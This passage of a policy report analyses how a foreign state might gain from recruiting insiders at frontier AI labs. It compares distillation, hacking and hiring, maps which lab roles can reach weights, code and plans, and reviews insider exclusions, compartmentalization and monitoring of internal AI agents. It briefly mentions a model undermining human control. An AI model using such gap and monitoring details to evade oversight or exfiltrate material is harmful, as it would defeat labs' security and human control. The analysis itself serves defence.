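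The agencies, by contrast, described distillation as the "critical core" of the firms' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The researcher's essay *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models give a lab an efficient start on reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback if the labs could no longer distill, with independent labs losing more than big technology companies that have their own data. The published disclosures do not measure distillation's contribution, so the technical arguments are the better guide for now, even though the people making them have not seen the Chinese labs' training runs.

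A lab can make distillation much less useful. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent and the reasoning text they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100. Lambert thinks answers without that reasoning would be very hard to train on. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said the restrictions pushed Chinese labs toward OpenAI. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, a trade Martindale describes as hard to stop.

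### Published work and lawful hiring

Published research and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give every state the same starting point. Outsiders can often work out much of the rest from limited information. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power for training. Part of what helped them was knowing that such a model was possible. A recruit who had described the general idea of o1 to his handlers would have given his state a head start of some months, but very little advantage after that.

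However, reimplementation takes experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that knowledge spilling over from other labs has not removed the need to find out what works. A recruit could perhaps reduce the computing needed by saying which experiments to skip. The continued experiments show that the other channels leave a gap, but not how much of it one person could fill.

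Lawful hiring comes closest to recruiting an insider, because an experienced employee knows what failed as well as what worked. The pool of potential hires is large. Chinese researchers made up 38 percent of the top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than the American share, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by Antena 3.

The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions tend to stay, though. Early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice DeepSeek's even after adjusting for purchasing power, according to Epoch AI. A foreign company can therefore hire some people from the frontier labs, but not necessarily those whose knowledge it most needs. The lab also knows who has left and can change its plans, while a recruit gives no such warning.

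### What the other channels leave out

Supporters of recruitment answer that these channels mostly supply results without the reasoning behind them. A copier does not learn from a model's answers what data went into it, the order of the training stages, or which settings the developers tried and rejected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. A copier who learned the architecture would still not know why the lab had chosen it over the alternatives. Companies also leave much of this out of their papers, since they rarely publish failed experiments.

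Distillation also cannot begin until a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The Cipher Brief's contributors consider unreleased internal models the real target because they are a lab's most advanced systems and the public has no access to them. A recruit on the right team could describe such a model months before any customer saw it.

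It is harder to show that a recruit adds much to hacking. A hacker who can read a lab's messages and documents can learn about failed experiments, reasoning and plans, if employees have written them down. The 2023 hacker read discussions of that sort, and could also have taken code if he had reached the right systems. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that thieves can reuse stolen AI code fairly quickly, whereas someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware.

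If a state's engineers try a stolen method and it fails, the documents may not explain why, and a former employee may have left before the method reached its current form. A recruit can look for the answer or, unlike a hacker, ask the colleague who knows it. He also hears things in meetings that nobody writes down, although a listening device could pick up some of them. He is therefore most useful to a state whose engineers are good enough to know what to ask.

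The table compares the channels that could supply each asset. The entries are judgments based on the cases above, and both hacking and recruitment would be less productive than shown against a well-defended lab.

| Asset | Remote intrusion | Distillation | Papers and open models | Lawful hiring | Role of a recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a released model | Rarely needed | Many of them, with further training | Similar abilities, often months later | Some help | Unnecessary |
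| General idea behind a visible method | Yes | Hints | Usually, within months | Yes | Unnecessary, except for a head start |
| Weights of a closed frontier model | Yes, if hackers reach the servers | No, only an imitation | No | No | One of several sources |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Yes, if hackers reach the model or its test results | No | No | A description, up to the last day at work | One of several sources |
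| Code and full training recipe | Yes, if hackers reach the right systems | No | Fragments | What the person remembers | One of several sources |
| Failed experiments and reasons for choices | What employees wrote down | No | Rarely | Up to the last day at work | One of several sources |
| Current plans | What employees wrote down | No | No | Soon out of date | One of several sources |
| Answers to new questions about current work | No | No | No | No | Only source |

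## Who inside a lab can reach the weights, the code and the plans

A recruit can answer a foreign state's questions about current work only if his job lets him see that work. Labs don't normally publish which jobs carry which permissions, for good reason. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious insider could exploit detailed information about access controls. Outsiders therefore have to infer who can see what from security research, the labs' safety policies and what each job involves.

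### What each job involves

Delaney and colleagues separate three kinds of access to a model: sending it questions and reading its answers, much as a customer does; fine-tuning it, which means training it further; and reading its weights. Most staff probably need only the first.

A model's weights exist in several places, and people have to run each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and on-premises deployment, where the model runs on a customer's own machines. Some of the people who could reach a copy may therefore work for another company, as did the person behind the Mistral leak of 2024.

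Code and documents usually circulate more widely. In the FrontierOrg example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first security level, where any employee can open any team's files, as current best practice. The second level limits sharing to those who need to know, which they call a meaningful departure from the open culture at many organizations, though they think most frontier developers may already take such measures. These are expert judgments that no published audit has confirmed. If they are right, managers largely decide what a researcher can read outside his own project, because no software enforces the boundaries at the second level.

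The 2023 breach at OpenAI fits that picture, since the hacker reached the employee forum but not the models.

The table shows what people in each role would probably see at a lab with informal need-to-know rules. The entries are inferences from the work each role involves, and two people with the same title may have quite different permissions.

| Role | Would normally see | Would not normally see |
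|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Architecture, training code and settings, data strategy, failed experiments in the team's area | Other teams' full recipes, commercial plans |
| Post-training researcher | Scoring methods, training examples, test results, the behavior of unreleased models | The full pretraining recipe |
| Infrastructure engineer | Systems that train or run models, sometimes including weights; enough of the architecture to make models efficient | The reasons behind many research choices, long-term plans |
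| Security or IT staff | Accounts, devices and activity logs; sometimes the controls around the weights | Research in any depth |
| Product staff | Planned features and release dates, unreleased models through an interface, customer feedback | Training code, weights |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract covers, such as model answers to rate | Most internal documents and code |
| Executive | Budgets, priorities, results from every team, the timing of large training runs | Weights and code, in daily work |

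The people with the best access to the weights are probably not the ones who understand them best. An infrastructure engineer may work every day on machines that load the weights without knowing why the researchers designed the model as they did, while a pretraining researcher may know exactly why but never need to open the file. A state that wanted both the weights and the reasoning behind the design would probably need two recruits, or one recruit and a successful hack.

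Security staff need broad access to do their work. They can see who is working on what, and some run the controls that restrict everyone else's access. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work. At a company of 3,000, that would be 150 to 300 people. Few of them could explain a training method, but they could tell a foreign intelligence service where to look for it.

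Executives know the most about research direction. They decide which projects get computing power, and they hear about failures from every team. In the October 2026 case at OpenAI, the hidden recorder was allegedly in an executive conference room.

Staff with no technical permissions can still describe a model before the public sees it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic used a version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

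### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company introduced the standard in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The goal is to be highly protected against most attempts to steal weights, including those by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees.

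However, the standard does not cover every employee. Anthropic promises robust controls against the risk from basic insiders, which a footnote defines as people who have no access, even temporary, to systems that process weights. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access, and "state-compromised" insiders. It also excludes state programs that target the company specifically, for example by compromising an insider.

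"Sophisticated" here describes a person's permissions. An engineer who knows nothing about espionage counts as sophisticated if he can ask for an hour's access to the right system, so the standard could exclude many more people than the word suggests. It also excludes a recruit whatever his job, because a state has compromised him.

Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That makes sense if the worry is that a stolen model will help somebody build a weapon. It does not cover a state that wants to catch up in AI, which would benefit from the weights even if the model were useless for weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, gave a different reason for excluding sophisticated insiders, saying that defending against them "requires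 security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

ASL-3 is also mainly about weights. Its general access controls probably protect some know-how too, but Anthropic set no goal in it of stopping employees from describing training methods to outsiders.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company promises to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. It also plans a state it calls "eyes on everything" for when models can greatly speed up AI research. It would then log all critical AI development centrally and use AI to search the logs for problems, including concerning behavior by human or AI insiders.

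Logging of this kind would make a recruit easier to catch, especially one who reads far outside his own project, but it wouldn't reduce what he can see through his work. The central log would also be an unusually complete record of how the lab builds its models, so the few people who can read all of it would be very attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

The industry recommendations include the stricter measures against insiders. At the same point, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls that bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO." It also recommends protecting weights to roughly the fourth level on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop a leading state's standard operations.

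This is a weaker commitment than the one it replaced. In 2025, Anthropic required security that would at least stop state-level theft of weights once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It now says it can't unconditionally commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, and promises to delay development to follow them only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. It has kept working on the problem, and by April 2026 had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, which it described in the February policy as aimed at security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

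The 2026 recommendations do not treat state-recruited employees separately from other malicious insiders. They also focus on the harm an insider could do with a model, so a recruit who quietly reported on research direction would be largely outside their scope.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards that are robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external," in the passage Delaney and colleagues quote. That phrase covers a state-recruited insider, but it also covers an angry employee acting alone, and it doesn't indicate how much outside help OpenAI should assume an insider has.

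Delaney and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 as evidence that labs recognize the risks of using models internally. The passage they quote is about a model that might undermine human control when the company uses it internally for important work. Some measures against this risk, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, could also limit a human insider, but the passage does not address state-recruited staff.

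Legislators have asked for relatively little on this subject. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost identical provisions that require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to follow that description. Neither law sets a minimum standard. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a bit further. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, which include state recruits as well as theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

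### How many people have access

None of these commitments includes a count of the people who can read a frontier lab's weights. RAND advised labs in 2024 to cut the number, and Anthropic's 2025 standard includes "weight access minimization and monitoring." Both suggest that the number at a careful lab has fallen, but outsiders cannot check this. Sella Nevo's example of a chief executive with 50 trusted employees was an illustration, and the real figure could be well above or below 50.

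Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level of access. The counts would include people who can read the weights of retired but highly capable models, which a lab might guard less carefully than its newest one. Developers would submit the counts in a confidential annex, so the public wouldn't see them.

From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors could use Anthropic's models through platforms that collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. Outside vendors vetted them. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on their traffic, so a malicious contractor might have got answers that a customer could not. For a state trying to catch up in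 AI, though, a contractor who only rates answers offers little more than a paid account does, unless they work with a model before its release.

Anthropic has widened staff access to some sensitive documents. In 2025, it promised its "regular-clearance staff" summaries of its safety reports with highly sensitive information removed, and it gave a smaller group a fuller version. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has promised regular-clearance staff unredacted risk reports. The public versions may leave out technical details of models and training methods, so a recruit with ordinary clearance can now read material that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish.

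The company does this so that employees can object if the public version gives a misleading impression of the risks, which they can't do without seeing what it leaves out. A rule that reduced what a recruit could learn would also make it harder for honest staff to check the company's claims.

### What compartmentalization costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing a lab's insights into compartments according to who needs them. A lab might separate new architecture designs from methods for running models cheaply, or its current abilities from its future research directions. The second division would protect plans, which a recruit can otherwise pick up in conversation.

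If a training recipe is divided among four teams and a foreign service has an independent 30 percent chance of recruiting someone in each, it has a 0.8 percent chance of recruiting in all four. In an undivided lab, a single recruit could be enough. The 30 percent is invented, and a quarter of a recipe may still be very useful to a state, but the example shows how much harder it becomes to get the whole recipe when it is divided.

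Higher security levels also place a greater burden on the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their first two levels to impose little burden and the third to bring noticeable constraints. At the third level, employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and software controls who can open its files. The fourth level also restricts staff outside the office, with rules about foreign travel, disclosing relationships, and where they may work remotely. At the fifth, staff on the most sensitive work stay in one compartment and may have to live on site.

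The fifth level especially hampers research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. It also limits the most protected insights to people who hold one country's security clearance or have passed an equivalent check, and rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals. A large American lab that adopted the rule would lose some of its foreign researchers' contributions to keep out a few state recruits, and it might never have had any.

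Whether compartments are worth it depends on how much they slow the lab. If they slowed its progress by 10 percent, it would lose a little more than a month of progress over a year. It would keep a bigger lead with compartments only if they prevented thefts that would have brought its rival closer by more than that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the drawbacks without giving figures, and a lab would have to estimate for itself both the slowdown and how much the prevented thefts would have helped its rival.

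Labs may hesitate to restrict internal access because doing so would certainly slow their work, while a theft might never happen. A lab's leaders can see a delayed experiment but may never find out about a successful theft, so they are likely to underestimate the harm from openness.

Compartments reduce the value of some recruits more than others. Some people must still see across teams to approve transfers between them, decide which projects to continue, and notice duplicated work. A state has more reason to recruit these people once everyone else knows less.

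### Internal AI agents

AI agents, which are models that can read files and write and run code to complete a task, now do much of the work that once required a person with access to the code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't show how much of the codebase any one agent can read.

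Delaney and colleagues expect agents that automate research to need extensive access to codebases, training infrastructure and the computing power to run experiments. This works against compartmentalization. If an agent can read every team's files and an employee can read only their own team's, the agent's answers may include material that the employee has no permission to open. This can happen without any ill intent, because the agent may find another team's file relevant to the question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this as an emerging risk, and security practitioners at frontier companies have told them it is a growing concern.

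A recruit's job title could matter less than the permissions of the tools his team uses. For example, a product engineer who would never have read the pretraining code might work with an AI assistant that has access to it.

AI agents may also put more of a lab's know-how into writing. Researchers often don't record failed experiments. An agent that runs the same experiment leaves behind instructions, code and results, and may also explain what went wrong. Those records would be as useful to a spy as to colleagues, whether the spy worked at the lab or had hacked into it.

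A lab can also train an internal model on its own code and documents. The model may then be able to explain the lab's methods, so somebody who stole its weights would also get part of the know-how. Starting at their second security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on the use of insights as training data. At the fourth, they would ban AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

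Agents can also help defenders, because a lab can log every request to an agent and look for unusual patterns, while a person who reads a document on a screen may leave little trace. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists among the company's safeguards automatic monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and monitoring of proposed changes to the company's code. A lab could also give each agent no more access than the employee it is working for, although the agent would then be less useful for work that crosses team boundaries.

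In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked frameworks for managing and auditing agents' permissions third in importance for the whole field, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since one co-author co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents. It defines the permissions priority by how agents interact with the world outside the company. Controlling what an agent reveals to the company's own employees is a somewhat different problem, and it matters more for defending against recruited insiders.

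## How much know-how one person can carry away

A recruit's permissions determine what he sees at work, but without copying files he can pass on only what he can remember and explain. People who think researchers' knowledge is the most valuable target assume that this is a lot, while scholars who have studied how technical skill spreads think one person can carry less. They repeatedly found capable engineers who had the published papers, or even the blueprints, and still could not make the technology work.

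The two groups are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. A researcher at a frontier lab knows some facts he could tell a handler in a minute, a good deal about what his colleagues have tried and what they plan, and his own part of a very large engineering project.

### What a researcher knows

DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla is a good example of an insight that fits in a sentence. The computing power needed to train a language model, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly

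C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Most labs had leaned toward size. OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion weights and trained it on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per weight worked much better. Substituting D = 20N gives C ≈ 120N², so the best number of weights for any budget is the square root of C/120. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which was four times as large, for about the same computing power.

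Before DeepMind published its finding that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a recruit who had heard the ratio in a meeting could have passed it on by telephone without understanding it. A state that could already train large models could have used it in its next run.

Speech is slow, but it is fast enough to pass on know-how. Linguists led by Christophe Coupé estimated in 2019 that people convey about 39 bits per second when they speak, whatever the language. That is about 17 kilobytes an hour, enough for many findings like DeepMind's. Reading out one terabyte of weights at the same rate would take about 6,500 years.

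Research direction takes longer to explain because it consists of many small facts, including which approaches failed. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 described two failed approaches to reasoning that the company had dropped. One rewarded the model for each good step in its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. The other had the model search through many possible continuations, much as a Go program searches through moves. Other groups were trying both ideas at the time to reproduce OpenAI's o1.

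Suppose that ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and a state's engineers test them one after another. They will need an average of 5.5 tests to find the one that works. If a recruit can tell them that six of the ten have already failed at his lab, they will need an average of 2.5 tests and less than half the computing power. If he can name the one that worked, they will need only one test to confirm it.

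The numbers are invented, and the saving is real only if a method that failed at one lab would also fail at another. A method can fail because of a bug, because the team gave up early, or because the models of the day were too small for it. A recruit who sat in the meetings may know why it failed. A state that had only a list of abandoned projects could rule out a method that would have worked.

No one person knows everything that makes a large engineering system work. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it used about 16,000 chips at once. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the run, about one every three hours, and most came from faulty hardware. Keeping such a run going takes software that spots failing chips, saves progress and restarts the work, along with people who know what to do when the software fails. Meta credited several hundred contributors. A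 researcher who chose the training data for such a run could tell a handler that the recovery software exists and roughly what it does, but that would be little help to anyone trying to write it.

### Lasers, bombs and fighter jets

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how a new type of gas laser spread from the Canadian defense laboratory that invented it. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

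Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or taken on someone from it. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. In a later conversation published by Fetz and Collins, Collins called the result very clean, because the people with working lasers were exactly the people who had spent time with others who had one.

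Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both succeeded. In another case, a laser's success depended on a property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. A recruit acting in good faith could likewise pass on an unnecessary requirement and leave out something essential because nobody at his lab has noticed it.

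A recruit would have one advantage over Collins's visitors, though, because he has every reason to volunteer what he knows. Laboratories that wanted to keep an edge answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about.

Collins's sample was small, and he did not claim that building from publications was impossible. Two European laboratories were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of their own, so people with the right background could sometimes solve the problem themselves. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports a much longer delay. Western physicists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire crystals until 1999, about 20 years after the originals, and Collins attributes at least some of the gap to missing tacit knowledge.

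MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the same idea to a field with far more money and secrecy. From the history of nuclear weapons and interviews with American designers, they concluded that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors, a country that wanted the bomb again would to some extent have to reinvent it.

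The basic idea of the atomic bomb was in place by early 1943, and most of the later work went into engineering that the Manhattan Project's physicists had expected to be simple. According to a study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

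According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Soviet Union took slightly longer than the Americans had to build an atomic bomb, even with a spy's detailed description of the design. Part of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay does not reflect tacit knowledge alone. Britain is stronger evidence. Several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet it also took longer than the original project.

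The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a case within one country. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests fizzled. They were also trying unusual designs and materials, which probably accounts for some of the failure. Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined program, but it makes the program fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. For a state racing a frontier lab, the delay may matter more than the early failures or the cost.

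Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, asked why China had struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive industrial and cyber espionage. They compared China with Imperial Germany, which took three to five years to match the Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary 1906 battleship. They judged that China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the American one twenty years after its program began.

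They argue that weapons have become so complex that no individual understands a whole one. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defecting or kidnapped engineer could therefore supply "only a fraction of the knowledge needed". Organizations can even lose their own knowledge. The United States spent about ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

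Stolen documents do not make up for the missing people. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that stolen designs may be out of date, may contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider, and may leave out how the parts fit together.

The comparison covers only two cases, a century apart, and modern fighters are harder to build than battleships for many reasons besides tacit knowledge, such as the machine-tool precision they require. China has also put its stealth fighter into service in large numbers since then. As with the bomb, the evidence supports a long delay but not a permanent barrier.

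### Whether software needs its authors

Most of these delays involved physical things. Someone copying a laser has to build a new one, which may differ from the original in ways nobody can see, but a copied program is identical to the original. The files for a training run contain its settings to the same precision the original engineers used, so the recipient doesn't have to ask how exact each one must be.

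AI engineers can also check their work quickly, by training a small model for a few hours, watching whether its errors fall, and changing one setting at a time. A nuclear weapons designer could fully check his work only by setting off a bomb. If tacit knowledge matters mainly because trial and error is slow, it should matter less in AI.

By the 1980s, nuclear weapons designers already worked largely with software, but they did not think it had replaced them. Their programs had up to a million lines of code. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs explained at best 95 percent of the physics and sometimes only 50 percent, and that a prediction within 25 percent of a bomb's measured yield was pretty good. They used test results to adjust the programs and judgment to decide when to trust them. According to Dennis, it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into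 a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

Something similar happens in a frontier lab, on a smaller scale. Engineers choose the settings for a large training run by extrapolating from small runs, and they can't keep repeating a run that costs tens of millions of dollars until it comes out right. Stolen code contains the settings that suited one lab's data, chips and model size. A thief who changes any of these has to adjust the settings, and to do that he needs to know why the lab chose them.

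The fighter jets are a poor guide to how easily stolen training code could be reused. Gilli and Gilli trace most delays in advanced weapons to software, and count 5.6 million lines of code in the F-35 against 1.7 million in the F-22. But a fighter's software has to work with one particular aircraft, while AI labs in different countries often train on the same Nvidia chips. Stolen training code would probably run on those chips with modest changes, but would need far more work to run on a Chinese-made chip.

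Over time, tacit knowledge also gets built into ordinary tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. The same has happened in AI, where engineers now download free software for jobs that took a specialist team a few years ago. So the skill surrounding older methods is the least protected and the least worth stealing. The newest methods, which a state would most want, still depend on the people who developed them.

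This is a problem for the idea that a recruit can deliver what is in his head. In Collins's study, skill passed between people who could visit, watch and call back. A recruit stays at his lab and talks to a handler, who is probably not an AI engineer, and he may never meet the people who use his information. He can pass on the number 20, the list of failures, and the name of the colleague whose method works. He is badly placed to teach anyone how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, even if he does it well himself. A state that wants that skill does better with someone who moves to work alongside its own engineers.

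### Researchers who moved to China

Some researchers do move, openly and lawfully, which gives outsiders something close to a natural experiment. The date of the move is public, and so are the new employer's models. Ideally one would calculate

effect of the hire = (change in the new employer's rate of progress) − (change at similar companies over the same period)

Wu Yonghui had spent about 17 years at Google and was a senior researcher at Google DeepMind when he joined ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in early 2025. He took charge of basic research in its Seed team, which builds its AI models. ByteDance had released a strong general model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, that January. In April the team published a reasoning model, Seed1.5-Thinking, and in June it released Doubao 1.6. The April model came so soon after his arrival that it must have been mostly other people's work. He could have had more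 influence on the June model, but ByteDance had released a good model before he came and would presumably have released another without him.

Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before he went to Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Tencent had released HY 2.0, a new version of its main model, earlier that month. He could have influenced it only in its last months of development, if at all. Later Tencent models are a better test of the know-how he brought, but by then he was also directing the work of whole teams.

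Nothing public suggests that either man took confidential material with him.

The cause is hard to isolate in either case. A company that hires a famous researcher has usually just decided to spend more on AI, so new chips and dozens of other hires arrive at about the same time. ByteDance and Tencent also had access to the same papers and open models as everyone else. DeepSeek's record doesn't help the case for star hires. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from abroad, and DeepSeek went on to release V3 and R1, which made it the best-known Chinese AI lab.

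Two or three cases cannot show that knowledge from American labs is worthless to a Chinese one, and DeepSeek may have been exceptional. But if one experienced person could bring a frontier lab's lead with him, some company that had hired such a person should have pulled visibly ahead of its rivals within a year or so. No such case is known. Wu and Yao also had far more chance to teach than a recruit would, since they could work with their new colleagues every day.

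### What the large pay packages bought

American companies have put prices on individual researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. That summer, The New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. That averages $62.5 million a year, more than six times the budget RAND allows for an entire standard operation by a leading state's intelligence service.

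It is tempting to conclude that a recruit's knowledge is worth similar sums, and that states are getting it cheaply. But a company that hires someone pays for several things at once:

pay ≈ what he already knows + the work he will do + the people he attracts and the loss to his old employer

A recruit in place gives the state only the first of these, with updates for as long as he stays. His future work goes to the lab he is spying on, and if he is good at his job, he helps it pull further ahead.

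Deitke's case suggests that the first term can be small. He had worked at a nonprofit research institute and co-founded a startup, but had never been on staff at a frontier lab, so Meta is very unlikely to have paid him $250 million for a rival's secrets.

Pay could also understate what secrets are worth. A researcher may lawfully take his general skill to a new job but not his old employer's trade secrets, so an honest company pays only for the skill. A state recruiting an insider would be willing to pay for the secrets too. It might also value some knowledge more than any company would, for instance if it wanted the knowledge for military use.

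Pay is weak evidence of how much an employee knows, partly because AI companies pay much of their compensation in stock, which can rise in value without the employee knowing any more. OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek valuations above $1 trillion when they go public, according to Mint. Pay packages do show that companies consider a very few people worth far more than the rest, which is consistent with most employees knowing a part of the work and a few being able to judge how the parts fit together.

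### What departing staff allegedly took as files

Lawsuits among AI companies offer some evidence of what people think they cannot carry in memory. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging a wider pattern in which another engineer had taken source code and a former finance executive knew how xAI builds data centers so quickly. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. A federal judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The litigation between OpenAI and Apple that Mint mentions also concerns files.

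These are allegations made by companies about people who had just joined a competitor. In most of them, the engineers already knew the work, and in some cases had done part of it themselves, but allegedly copied files anyway, at considerable legal risk. They would have had little reason to do so if memory had been good enough. Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer, also took thousands of pages of documents.

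The claim about the finance executive is the exception, because xAI was worried about what he knew as well as what he might have copied. Knowing how a company organizes data center construction is more like knowing its research direction than having its code, in that a person can explain it without notes.

Lawsuits are a skewed sample, however. Copying leaves evidence that a company can bring to court, but a remembered idea usually leaves none, and California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from working for competitors. An engineer who left with only a good idea would therefore not appear in these cases. People also copy their own work out of habit or for innocent reasons. The suits therefore support only the narrower point that detailed engineering is hard to carry in one's head. They leave open how much compact insight leaves the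 labs when people change jobs.

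## How long stolen know-how stays useful, and who can use it

A stolen insight can lose its value if other developers find the same thing, or something better, before the thief has got much out of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this limit "shelf life." The insight may also be of little value to a state that lacks the means to use it.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing power a developer needs each year to train a model of a given ability. If a new technique halves the requirement, a developer can train as if it had twice as many chips. Researchers call the combined quantity effective compute:

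effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the methods

The best-known estimate, published in 2024 by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors, is that the efficiency of language model pretraining tripled each year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months.

Ho's next study produced a higher figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining their results on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

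C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much ability extra computing adds. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with e^(Δb/k) times less computing. The team found Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, so the computing needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

The weak point is k. Estimating it requires a family of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods, and the team had enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama. The estimate was 4× a year using the Llama 2 models and 20× using the Llama 3.1 models. The full range was 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

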